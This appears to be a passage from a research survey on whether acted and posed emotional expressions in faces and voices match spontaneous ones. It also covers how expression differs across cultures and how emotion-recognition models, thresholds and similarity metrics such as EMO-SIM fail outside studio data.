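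Posed photographs also look least convincing when they show negative emotions. Dawel and colleagues had participants rate the photographs in the four most widely used databases for naturalness as well as genuineness. They told participants that a natural expression could be deliberate, such as a polite smile, as long as people show it in everyday life. Even by this more lenient standard, the average rating was on the unnatural side for 47 percent of the disgust photographs, 42 percent of the anger photographs and 35 percent of the fear photographs, compared with 1 percent of the happiness photographs. Researchers who compare responses to happy and angry faces from these databases are therefore also comparing fairly natural pictures with less natural ones.

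How natural the faces looked varied widely between databases, which makes it hard to attribute unnaturalness to posing itself. Participants found 10 percent of the fearful faces in the Karolinska database unnatural but 56 percent of those in NimStim, although the people in both had been asked to pose a named emotion.

### Acting and stereotyping

Acted expressions need not be stereotyped, though people often treat the two as the same. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied professional actors whose expressions were mostly not stereotyped. The photographer Howard Schatz had given the actors detailed situations for two books of portraits, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Le Mau and colleagues used 604 of the photographs and had 839 people rate the written scenarios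 for 13 emotions without seeing the pictures. They assigned each scenario to the emotion rated strongest. Three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

The researchers compared each face with the expression that basic emotion theory predicts. According to this theory, certain emotions each have a characteristic expression that people across cultures share. The match score was

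$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{movements in common}}{\text{movements in the face} + \text{movements in the prediction}}$$

If an actor makes four facial movements and the theory predicts three, two of which match the actor's, the score is 4/7, or 0.57; a perfect match scores 1. The average across emotions was 0.32. Only happiness (0.50), fear (0.44), surprise (0.44) and awe (0.63) had median scores of at least 0.4, the study's threshold for moderate reliability, and awe had only two scenarios. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios for other emotions.

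This suggests that stereotyped expressions come less from acting itself than from the prompts actors are given. In a typical study, participants hear one sentence, such as that someone has insulted them and they are angry, and then pose an expression. With so little detail, they tend to produce the stereotyped one. The biker has more to respond to, including the other driver and what he means to do next, and his face may show some of that instead of a standard scowl.

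The study did not test this directly, since no actor also posed plain "anger" for comparison. Schatz presumably preferred varied pictures to keep the two books interesting. Varied portrayals may still be inaccurate, because actors' faces could vary in ways that other people's do not. However, Le Mau and colleagues point out that people who are actually angry also scowl about 30 percent of the time.

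The scenario also influenced how observers rated the faces. Ratings of a face shown with its scenario correlated more strongly with other people's ratings of the scenario alone (median .84) than with ratings of the face alone (.66). A label that depends on the scenario may therefore describe something the face alone does not convey. Replacing stock poses with rich scenes makes a corpus more varied, but it also makes the labels harder to recover from the picture.

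### Felt emotion and the predicted face

Psychologists disagree about how often people who feel an emotion make the face an actor would pose for it. Critics who call posed faces unrealistic assume that people usually make some other face. In a long review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) concluded that expressions of the same emotion vary substantially across cultures, across situations and even between people in the same situation. They add that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion.

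*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three meta-analyses of how happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise relate to their predicted facial expressions. The average co-occurrence of an emotion with its full predicted expression was .13, rising to .23 when partial expressions were included. If these figures are read as proportions, people who felt an emotion showed the complete expression about one time in eight, and at least part of it about one time in four. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was .30. Agreement was greatest for disgust and least for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

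Witkower and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of meta-analytic effects in social and personality psychology. They see no reason to dismiss it when psychologists take much weaker effects seriously.

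Part of the disagreement is about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues ask whether emotions and facial expressions are related, while Barrett and colleagues also ask whether an observer could infer the emotion from the face. In their review, Barrett and colleagues counted support as strong only if people made the predicted expression in more than 70 percent of cases of an emotion and rarely made it with other emotions. A correlation that is fairly strong by the usual standards can still fail this test.

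Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30 of those and in 45 of the other 900. The person is then six times as likely to scowl when angry as when not, and the correlation between scowling and anger is .28, close to the meta-analytic average for intensity. But an observer who infers anger from every scowl will be wrong 60 percent of the time and will miss 70 percent of the angry moments. Both camps could accept these numbers. For a system that has to infer a caller's feelings, the error rates matter more than how the correlation compares with other effects in psychology.

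The rest of the disagreement is about which studies to count. Witkower and colleagues object that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that follow the same person through several emotional states. Such studies can detect a link that comparisons between people miss, because one person may grin at a weak joke while another barely smiles at a very good one. Witkower and colleagues also object to leaving studies of "amusement" out of the main analyses of happiness, and argue that including both kinds of study would have made the measured effects larger. The second objection depends on whether amusement is a form of happiness or a separate emotion with its own expression, which a meta-analysis can't settle.

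Faces may also carry information about feelings that tests of the six predicted expressions miss. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos and used the data, rather than predefined expressions, to identify which movements went with which reported feelings. Facial movement predicted at least 12 dimensions of emotional experience, despite very large differences between individuals. This is good evidence against the view that facial movements reveal little about feelings, but it does not validate the six predicted expressions.

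### Intensity, instruction and what remains

Intensity explains much of how clearly an expression conveys one emotion. In Juslin and colleagues' last study, listeners agreed far more about the emotion in intense spontaneous speech than in mild spontaneous speech. In Krumhuber and colleagues' study, the more intense viewers found a face, the better they recognised its emotion (standardised coefficient of .50). Spontaneous expressions therefore seem inherently vague partly because the recordings researchers have managed to collect are mild.

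Prototypical faces seem to depend more on the instruction than on the strength of the emotion. In the 444 of Le Mau and colleagues' scenarios that participants rated as strongly emotional, the average match with the predicted expressions was 0.30, about the same as in the full set.

Viewers rated two posed databases, ADFES and GEMEP, among the most intense of the 14 that Krumhuber and colleagues compared. Software correctly classified 97 percent of the expressions in ADFES, where people had to perform specific ones, but only 34 percent in GEMEP, where actors played out scenarios. GEMEP's percentage was lower than that of some spontaneous databases. Some of the difference between ADFES and GEMEP may come from GEMEP's actors moving their heads more, which makes faces harder to classify. Viewers found GEMEP about as natural as the most natural spontaneous recordings.

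When intensity is matched, acted and spontaneous voices still differ in how genuine they sound and in a few acoustic patterns. None of these studies matched both intensity and instruction, so better instructions might reduce these differences further. In Juslin and colleagues' test of genuineness, the gap was smallest at high intensity, where GEMEP supplied 10 of the 17 posed clips. Good direction may have narrowed the gap, or strong emotion may be harder to doubt. The narrowing was no longer statistically significant without the Swedish clips, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. Juslin and colleagues believe that most lay listeners may already be unable to tell the best portrayals from spontaneous speech, but a classifier could still detect acoustic differences that those listeners miss.

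## How expression varies across cultures

Suppose a Japanese and an American viewer watch the same comedy clip, and a recogniser gives their faces joy scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The American may have enjoyed the clip more. Both may also have enjoyed it equally, but the Japanese viewer followed a display rule, a learned norm about when to show, hide or exaggerate an emotion. The Japanese viewer may instead have expressed the same joy with different facial movements. The difference may also come from the observers who labelled the training data, because people from different cultures can read the same face differently, just as annotators can disagree about which answer is helpful.

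If the American really did enjoy the clip more, the scores should differ. The other explanations all break measurement invariance, because a score of 0.4 would mean different things for Japanese and American faces. They also require different fixes. Rescaling the scores might compensate for milder displays, but it can't help with a movement the recogniser has never learned. If the labels reflect one culture's reading of faces, people from the other culture have to relabel the data.

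### Matching faces to words

Psychologists who consider expressions universal rely heavily on experiments from around 1970. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ekman and Wallace Friesen asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the emotions in these faces with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised posed American faces. Shared culture alone cannot easily explain agreement between such different groups.

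However, the recognition experiments made agreement easy. The experimenter typically told a short story about an emotion and had the participant choose between two or three posed photographs, or showed one photograph with a short list of emotion words. A participant can score well above chance on these tasks without recognising any particular emotion. For example, someone who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones might have to pick one of six words for each of six faces. The smile is usually the only pleasant face, so this person gets it right and guesses among the other five words for the rest. The average score is (100 + 5 × 20)/6, or 33 percent, twice what pure guessing would produce.

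Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, compared forced choice with free description. They chose the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still hunt and gather much of their food on the African savannah, because some universalists argue that expressions evolved to help hunter-gatherers there. In the first experiment, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans described six posed faces in their own words. The Americans used the expected emotion word 73 percent of the time and the Hadza 24 percent.

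About two-thirds of the Hadza called the scowling face angry, but they also called the pouting face angry (26 percent) more often than sad (12 percent). Many described actions instead of feelings, and 42 percent said the pouting person was crying. A universalist could reasonably count "crying" as recognising sadness, although 17 percent also used it for the face with a wrinkled nose, which is supposed to show disgust. Vocabulary may also explain some of the gap. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, so a participant may have recognised an emotion without having a separate word for it.

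The second experiment removed the vocabulary problem by having participants hear a story that named an emotion and then choose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 Hadza did better than chance. When the faces matched in pleasantness and arousal, only 28 did. The group average was still above chance on these harder trials, so the Hadza may have recognised something specific to each emotion. They may also have reasoned from the situation, for example by choosing wide eyes for someone who needs to see in the dark.

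According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, two independent teams began testing universality in the field in the 2010s. Gendron's team worked with the Himba of Namibia and later the Hadza, while Carlos Crivelli and colleagues worked with Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. Both teams found that people often described faces with words such as "laughing" or "looking". Crivelli's team also tried photographs of spontaneous expressions from Papua New Guinea, and participants still didn't consistently infer the predicted emotions, so the use of posed foreign faces can't fully explain the results.

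Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments on emotion perception in small-scale societies between 2008 and the time of their paper. Four had results consistent with universality, and three of those used forced choice. Barrett, a co-author, is on one side of the dispute, but the pattern suggests that the results depend partly on the method.

### Dialects and accents

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) combined the results of many recognition studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. They found that people recognise emotions in other groups' expressions better than chance, but are more accurate with expressions from their own group. One would expect this in-group advantage if expressions share a common core but vary between groups.

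The in-group advantage doesn't always appear. In *The Recognition of Cross-Cultural Emotional Faces Is Affected by Intensity and Ethnicity*, 27 Japanese adults judged ambiguous happy and angry expressions more accurately on Caucasian faces than on Japanese ones. The study is small and covers only two emotions, but it suggests that raters from a speaker's own culture may not always produce the best labels.

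An in-group advantage could come from the faces or from the observers. To study the faces, Elfenbein and colleagues had 30 students from Quebec and Gabon pose emotions in response to scenarios. According to a review by Gallant and colleagues, the two groups moved their faces differently, especially for emotions that usually arise between people, such as anger, shame and happiness. Expressions of disgust and fear varied less. Another study in the review covered 22 emotions in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The core movements were largely the same, but the researchers identified 104 "accents" specific to one culture. For example, Indian students more often puckered their lips with an open mouth for positive emotions, and Chinese students more often lowered their heads for negative ones.

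Rachael Jack and colleagues studied the observers using reverse correlation, a method that uses people's responses to random faces to work out what they expect an expression to look like. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes the procedure. On each trial, a computer selected a few of 42 facial movements at random, gave each a random timing and strength, and combined them into a 1.25-second animation. The participant then said which of six emotions the face showed, if any. Most random faces look like nothing in particular, but if someone answers "happy" mainly when the lip corners rise, analyzing enough trials will reveal that pattern, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand what happiness looks like.

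Jack's team tested 15 European and 15 Chinese participants. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the Europeans associated each emotion with its own set of facial movements, while the Chinese participants' sets were less consistent and partly overlapped between emotions. The Europeans also relied more on the mouth, and the Chinese participants more on the eyes. A recogniser that learned mainly from mouths could therefore miss the eye cues that many Chinese viewers look for.

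The team later modelled more than 60 emotions. In *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), Gosetti and Jack report that four patterns, which mostly distinguish pleasant from unpleasant and high from low arousal, underlie the expressions in both Western European and East Asian participants. Each culture adds its own variations to these patterns. For example, both groups expect a delighted person to smile and raise the cheeks, but the Europeans also expect raised eyebrows and an open mouth, while the East Asians expect a more serene expression.

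*Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024) separates the facial movements observers use to identify an emotion from those they use to judge its intensity. In the study, 60 Western Europeans and 60 East Asians each judged 2,400 random animations. The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier on one group's expectations and tested it on the other's. Across cultures, the classifier could identify happiness, surprise and sadness, but not whether they were intense. For anger, it could tell whether the emotion was intense but could not identify it. An emotion recogniser could therefore identify happiness correctly in both cultures even if its score, which many people would read as a degree of happiness, did not carry over from one culture to the other.

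Reverse correlation measures the expressions observers expect to see, which may differ from the ones people actually make. This limitation matters less for synthetic faces. When Jack's team replaced a virtual agent's standard "universal" expressions with ones derived from each culture's participants, East Asian users recognised its emotions more accurately, and both groups found it more human-like.

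### Display rules and posed expressions

The classic study of display rules compared Japanese and American students watching stressful films. According to Gallant and colleagues, the Japanese students covered their negative reactions with smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. A recogniser that treated those smiles as signs of enjoyment would label the Japanese students incorrectly.

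Photographs of 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics suggest that masking an emotion takes time. Athletes from different cultures reacted alike at the moment of winning or losing. Within a few seconds, those from collectivist cultures were masking their emotions more, and those from individualist cultures were expressing them more. A recogniser's outputs could therefore be comparable across cultures in the first second after an event but not in the fifth.

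Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people produce expressions and concluded that posed expressions vary more across cultures than spontaneous ones. This is plausible, because someone who poses an expression has to think about what other people will understand. If so, it would be a problem for acted labels, since a recogniser trained on actors would learn more of one culture's conventions than one trained on spontaneous faces.

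But the evidence for this conclusion is thin. The review lists cultural differences in all four studies of posed expressions and in eight of the fourteen that looked only at spontaneous ones. One of those four, however, tested only Japanese people, and another compared children from Paris with children from the French Riviera. Only one study in the review directly compared posed and spontaneous expressions, using anger and disgust in 164 Chinese and Dutch students. It did find larger differences between the two groups when the students posed.

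In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) asked 65 Japanese people to show what their faces would normally do in six short scenarios, such as receiving a long-wanted present or smelling kitchen garbage. Each scenario also named the emotion. The same people then imitated photographs of the prototypical expressions. They could practise both tasks in front of a screen showing their own face. Sato and colleagues scored both sets of expressions with FaceReader, commercial software trained to recognise emotions from prototypical faces.

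When participants imitated the photographs, the software scored the intended emotion highest for all six expressions. When they acted out the scenarios, the intended emotion clearly scored highest only for happiness and surprise. The angry and sad faces scored as high for "neutral" as for the intended emotion, and the fearful faces scored higher for neutral than for fear. The faces of people acting out smelling garbage scored higher for anger than for disgust.

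Participants made the prototypical faces when working from photographs, so anatomy can't explain why they didn't make them in the scenarios. Japanese display rules might, especially since an experimenter sat in the room, but Sato and colleagues had no comparison group to test this. They also point out that Canadian actors and Italian laypeople in earlier scenario studies left out the wrinkled nose that is supposed to mark disgust. The prototypes may therefore be a poor description of what people do in any culture. The result also complicates the idea that actors produce stereotypes because their prompts are so short. These prompts were short and named the emotion, but most of the resulting expressions were still not prototypical.

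### Large samples

With the largest cross-cultural data sets, researchers can look for whatever patterns exist instead of asking whether six prototypes are universal. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen and colleagues tested whether the link they found between facial reactions to videos and reported feelings holds across countries. They used the average expression each video produced to predict the average feelings viewers reported. Predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.70 within the United States and 0.80 within Japan. When the researchers applied the American model to Japanese faces, the correlation fell to 0.01.

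They then standardised each of their 102 measures of expression within each country by subtracting the country's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised the American model's correlation in Japan from 0.01 to 0.67. They estimate that it also raised the share of expressions' meaning common to both countries from 16 to 81 percent. This is strong evidence that Americans and Japanese people express similar feelings through similar facial movements, and differ mostly in how strongly they make each movement.

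However, the gap between regions varied by expression. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60 percent more pronounced in North America and Europe, while a few others were slightly more pronounced in Japan. A uniform reduction in the Japanese measurements would have left the original correlation largely intact. With uneven differences, a recogniser would need a separate correction for each kind of expression, and enough data from each group to calculate it.

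The Japanese sample had only 61 people, who each watched 274 videos on average. Cowen and colleagues told participants to use their faces expressively, after some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions. That instruction may have weakened the display rules the study might otherwise have measured, or the two groups may have followed it to different degrees. The high correlations depend on averaging over many people. A single viewer's face predicted the average feelings about a video with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

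Brooks and colleagues had people in six countries imitate and rate photographed expressions to learn which facial movements have the same meaning everywhere. They trained their network on each country's ratings separately, without specifying which words were translations of each other. They found 28 dimensions of expression and describe 21 as largely universal. Twelve had directly matching labels in all six countries: anger, boredom, concentration, disgust, fear, joy, pain, sadness, sexual desire, tiredness, triumph and positive surprise. Four had closely related labels, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The other five (calmness, confusion, disappointment, distress and interest) fitted the pattern everywhere but were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the fewest participants.

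The other seven dimensions varied more. Participants in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, Ethiopians with determination, and Venezuelans with craving. An expression that meant determination in three countries meant anger or joy elsewhere. Overall, the six countries shared 63 percent of the variation in meaning. The remaining 37 percent reflects imperfect translation and sampling error as well as real cultural differences.

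These results are hard to reconcile with the Hadza's free descriptions, but differences between the studies could explain some of the gap. Brooks and colleagues' participants all had computers with webcams, chose their labels from a list, and may well have watched many of the same films. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that globalisation could account for some of the similarity they found. Both papers also list among their authors' affiliations Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition technology and so benefits if faces turn out to be readable. However, Cowen and colleagues say their findings don't support reading a person's emotion directly from facial movements.

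### One threshold for two groups

Differences in intensity matter most when a system uses a single cut-off, as Liu and colleagues' reward did when it counted every utterance scoring above 0.5 as happy. Imagine a joy recogniser with the same cut-off and two groups of users who feel joy equally often and equally strongly. When they are joyful, group A's faces score 0.64 on average and group B's score 0.40, which makes A's displays 60 percent stronger. Neutral faces average 0.20 in both groups. If all these scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, the recogniser will count the following shares of moments as joyful:

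| Cut-off | A, joyful | B, joyful | Either group, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 82% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.26 | 99% | 82% | 34% |

With a threshold of 0.50, the recogniser misses three-quarters of group B's joy. Lowering the threshold to 0.26 for group B alone would detect joy equally often in both groups, but the recogniser would then label a third of B's neutral moments as joy. In this example, a milder display is harder to tell from no display, whatever the threshold.

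A reward built on the 0.50 cut-off would favour group A. Suppose developers reward a chatbot whenever a user looks joyful after a reply, and one style of reply delights only group A while another delights only group B. Even if group A makes up a quarter of users and group B the rest, group A's preferred style earns an average reward of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for group B's. Training would therefore push the chatbot towards the style that most users don't enjoy.

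An animated character trained with the same reward would learn to show joy as strongly as group A does, whoever is watching. Gosetti and Jack note that people in some Eastern cultures associate broad smiles with naivety or incompetence, so the character could make a worse impression on these viewers as its reward increased.

In recital 44 of the AI Act, EU legislators expressed serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions, partly because expression varies considerably across cultures, across situations, and even within one person. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

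## What classifiers learn from acted data

By 2020, at least 16 companies were selling software that recognises emotions in faces, but independent tests were rare and mostly used posed expressions. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight of the products on 937 videos. In 467 videos, people posed one of six emotions for a psychologist. In the other 470, students watched film and television scenes meant to provoke those emotions. Fourteen human observers watched every video and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion". The observers agreed with the labels supplied with the videos 72 percent of the time, while the products' accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 percent.

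The two best products came close to human accuracy on the posed videos, but most of the eight did worse on the spontaneous ones. The products tended to confuse the same emotions that people confused in posed faces, but this resemblance was much weaker for spontaneous faces. Their errors on spontaneous faces therefore can't be explained only by some faces being hard for everyone.

The overall accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the spontaneous set contained 196 happy videos and only 3 angry ones. For example, a product that recognised 90 percent of happy faces and 30 percent of faces showing any other emotion in both sets would score 40 percent on the posed set, where the emotions are equally common, and 55 percent on the spontaneous set. A common emotion that is easy to recognise can therefore hide part of a real drop in performance on spontaneous faces. The spontaneous labels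 were also only the database creators' own judgement of each video.

Dupré and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that isolates one likely cause. Yitzhak and colleagues found that a program called CERT recognised 89 percent of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21 percent of subtle ones that lacked the prototypical movements. People's accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 percent, so most of the subtle faces still showed a recognisable emotion. None of the expressions was spontaneous, so spontaneity can't explain CERT's drop. CERT seems to have learned the prototypical pattern, which posed faces tend to follow more closely than spontaneous ones.

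Newer face models still have this problem. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five of them on pictures of children. Accuracy ranged from 66 to 96 percent on posed studio portraits from the Radboud database, and from 49 to 64 percent on a more varied set. On videos of spontaneous expressions, the models performed near chance, but the videos were also hard for other reasons: the children moved and talked, most frames were neutral, and the models classified single frames while each label described a whole clip.

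Training on photographs from the web doesn't necessarily avoid posed faces. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) searched existing collections for signs of posing, such as a recognisable actor in a film scene, the plain background of a stock photo, or a smile without raised cheeks. These signs reveal only the more obvious cases, because there is no established way to tell whether an unsmiling face is posed.

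### From actors to other speakers

*MAJIC* (Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading audio-based emotion recogniser was about 85 percent accurate on professional actors and 65 percent on people without training. The untrained speakers' pitch varied much less from one emotion to another than the actors' did, which suggests that the recogniser depends on the strong contrasts that trained actors produce. Both groups were enacting the emotions, so the result doesn't show how the recogniser would do on spontaneous speech, though it is sometimes taken as a comparison of acted and natural speech.

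Some of the untrained speakers may have acted badly. In a survey afterwards, 60 percent said they found it hard to express fear without something to provoke it. However, three annotators reviewed part of the recordings and their labels agreed closely with the speakers' own, so people could apparently hear the intended emotions.

In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied real speech from telephone calls in which an automated agent checks on eye patients. Three annotators labelled 150 patient turns from six calls, half of them frustrated and half not. For comparison, the researchers chose 150 turns with a similar spread of lengths from IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations. They matched the lengths because about 59 percent of patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13 percent of IEMOCAP's.

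Three general-purpose audio language models, which can answer questions about a recording, then classified every turn twice, once from the audio and once from the transcript. Their accuracy was 8.1 percentage points lower on the real calls, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 15.6 points, so the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Sound quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers put acted recordings through a simulated telephone line, one model's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 82.2 percent and another's rose from 80.0 to 83.3 percent.

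This deficit shows that the calls were harder, but not that training on actors was the cause, because nobody had trained these models specifically on IEMOCAP for the task. To test that, Michael and colleagues trained small classifiers on 1,810 acted turns, using input from WavLM, a pretrained speech model. The classifiers were 6.1 to 11.3 percentage points less accurate on the real calls than on acted turns they had not seen. The one that did best on the calls scored 70.0 percent there and 76.1 percent on acted speech.

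Training on real calls instead of acted speech barely helped in this small study. On 24 further calls, a classifier trained on acted speech reached 62.8 percent and one trained on calls from the same service reached 63.0 percent. The second classifier had less than half as many training turns, so real calls may still be better training data per turn. But the small difference is a reason not to blame every failure outside the studio on acting.

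### Adapting a recogniser without labels

A developer who has no labelled natural speech might try to adapt a finished recogniser while people are using it. This is called test-time adaptation, and Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared 11 methods. Six of them try to make the recogniser more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

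$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the recogniser gives to emotion $c$. If it gives four emotions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28. If it gives one emotion 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59. The adaptation lowers entropy, so it pushes predictions towards the second pattern. This works well when the recogniser's top prediction is usually right, but does harm when that prediction is wrong or the speaker sounds partly angry and partly sad.

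Dong and colleagues trained a recogniser on IEMOCAP's scripted scenes and tested it on the improvised ones. Without adaptation, it chose the correct emotion out of four for 51.3 percent of turns. The best adaptation method raised this to 51.5 percent and the worst lowered it to 46.1 percent. The same actors produced both kinds of speech, although Dong and colleagues call the improvised speech natural. They also describe the improvised speech as usually more intense than the scripted speech, whereas one would expect everyday speech to be less intense than studio speech.

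The scripts may have caused a different problem. Every pair of actors performed the same plays, so a given line usually came with the same emotion, and a recogniser could learn to predict the emotion from the words instead of the tone. If it did, none of these methods could correct the error, because they use no labels that would show the words were the wrong cue.

### Learning the speakers

A classifier learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, including patterns that have nothing to do with emotion. Researchers often miss this because they split a corpus at random, which puts recordings of the same speakers in both the training and test sets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured the effect of this overlap by training seven recognisers from five published papers on three acted corpora, first with a random split and then with separate speakers for training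 and testing.

Accuracy fell in all 21 combinations, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. The smallest drop, from 96.8 to 89.9 percent, was for a recogniser built on wav2vec2, a model pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech. The largest was from 88.1 to 25.0 percent, where guessing would give 14.3 percent. Liu and colleagues also tested the recogniser behind their speech reward only on familiar speakers, and it would probably have done worse on new ones.

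Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers instead of emotions. Their results don't support a claim this strong. In RAVDESS, every actor performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't by itself reveal the emotion. The recogniser also has to learn how that actor sounds when angry, which is information about emotion even though it may not apply to anyone else. It can also memorise near-duplicates, because each actor says the same sentence twice in the same way and a random split often puts one recording in the training set and the other in the test set.

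Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of recordings to the training data, made the random split even easier. The researchers followed the original papers in creating the copies before dividing the corpus, so a test clip could be a pitch-shifted version of a training clip. The four recognisers trained with augmentation lost 29 to 63 points when the test speakers were kept out of the training data, while the three trained without it lost 7 to 31. The two groups also differ in design, but the copies probably account for some of the larger drops.

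The number of speakers also matters. The drop to 25.0 percent came from SAVEE, which has only four speakers. Setting one aside for testing leaves at most three to learn from, and almost any recogniser would struggle with so few. But small corpora can't be the whole explanation, because one recogniser fell from 80.4 to 49.6 percent on EARS, which has 107 speakers.

### Similarity without emotion

Developers of expressive speech systems often want a generated clip to match the emotion of a reference recording, without having to name that emotion. They measure the match with EMO-SIM, which compares the two clips' embeddings, the lists of numbers that an emotion recogniser computes from a recording before it chooses a label. The recogniser is usually emotion2vec. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The False Resonance*, define the score as

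$$\text{EMO-SIM}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{(e_i - \mu) \cdot (e_j - \mu)}{\|e_i - \mu\| \, \|e_j - \mu\|}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the two clips and μ is the average embedding in the data set. The score runs from −1 to 1. Most developers leave out the subtraction of μ, and then almost any two clips score between 0.92 and 0.98.

Tsai and colleagues built triplets of recordings to find out what the EMO-SIM score responds to. Suppose the reference is an actor angrily saying that it is eleven o'clock. The second clip is the same actor angrily saying a different sentence, and the third is the same actor sadly saying that it is eleven o'clock. If EMO-SIM measures emotion, the reference should be closer to the other angry clip than to the sad one.

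Suppose each embedding has just two numbers after subtracting μ. One is 1 for anger and −1 for sadness, and the other is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. The reference is then (1, 3), the other angry clip is (1, −3) and the sad clip is (−1, 3). The reference's similarity to the other angry clip is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, and its similarity to the sad clip is (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.8. The sad clip is more similar because the embedding depends more on the sentence than on the emotion.

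Tsai and colleagues ran four versions of the test. The table gives the percentage of triplets in which the clip with the matching emotion scored higher, where random choices would give 50%. The last column is for emotion2vec+ large, a version with further training on emotion labels. Gao and colleagues used the same model to judge their happy speech. The column has no CREMA-D results because the model was trained on CREMA-D.

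| Triplet | CREMA-D | MSP-Improv | MSP-Improv, emotion2vec+ large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips drawn at random | 55.7 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| Same speaker and words in all three | 63.1 | 49.8 | 65.2 |
| Only the wrong-emotion clip shares the reference's speaker | 43.9 | 37.9 | 55.2 |
| Only the wrong-emotion clip shares the reference's words | 3.4 | 20.1 | 50.1 |

EMO-SIM scored 3.4 percent, much worse than guessing, because it almost always preferred the clip with the same words to the clip with the same emotion. The speaker mattered less, but still enough to push the base model below chance. Further training removed the strong bias towards the wrong clip, but the score was still no better than chance when the words were a distraction. Tsai and colleagues describe MSP-Improv as spontaneous speech, although its creators call it an acted corpus, so the difference between the two corpora is weak evidence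 about acting.

Despite these failures, emotion2vec may still be useful as a classifier. In the two-number example, a classifier that used only the first number would label every clip correctly. A classifier learns during training which parts of the embedding to ignore, while EMO-SIM uses all of them. High classification accuracy is therefore no evidence that similarity scores from the same model measure emotion.

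In practice, developers often compare systems that copy the same voice and speak the same text, so neither can distort the score in the way the triplets were designed to test. Tsai and colleagues also tested this case by asking five researchers to listen to pairs of synthetic clips with the same cloned voice and words, and choose the one closer in emotion to a reference. On the 400 comparisons where at least four of the five agreed, the emotion2vec+ models matched the listeners' choice only 52 to 65 percent of the time. A developer who used EMO-SIM to choose between systems would often choose the one that listeners found less faithful, which is one reason some researchers now train similarity measures on human judgements.

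### When words and tone conflict

People who sound happy usually say happy things, so in most recordings a model can use the words as a cue to emotion. To find out whether it relies on words or tone, researchers need recordings in which the two conflict. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) used three speech synthesisers to produce 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones copied from acted recordings in ESD. They included angry and sad versions of "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"

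Four audio language models then classified the clips, under instructions to use only the tone of voice and ignore what the words meant. When a sentence named an emotion outright, the models gave the emotion in the words 80 to 100 percent of the time and the emotion in the voice 25 to 29 percent of the time. A model that ignored the voice would still match it 25 percent of the time, because each sentence appears in all four tones. Across all the sentences, Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.65 between the models' answers and the words and 0.08 between their answers and the voice.

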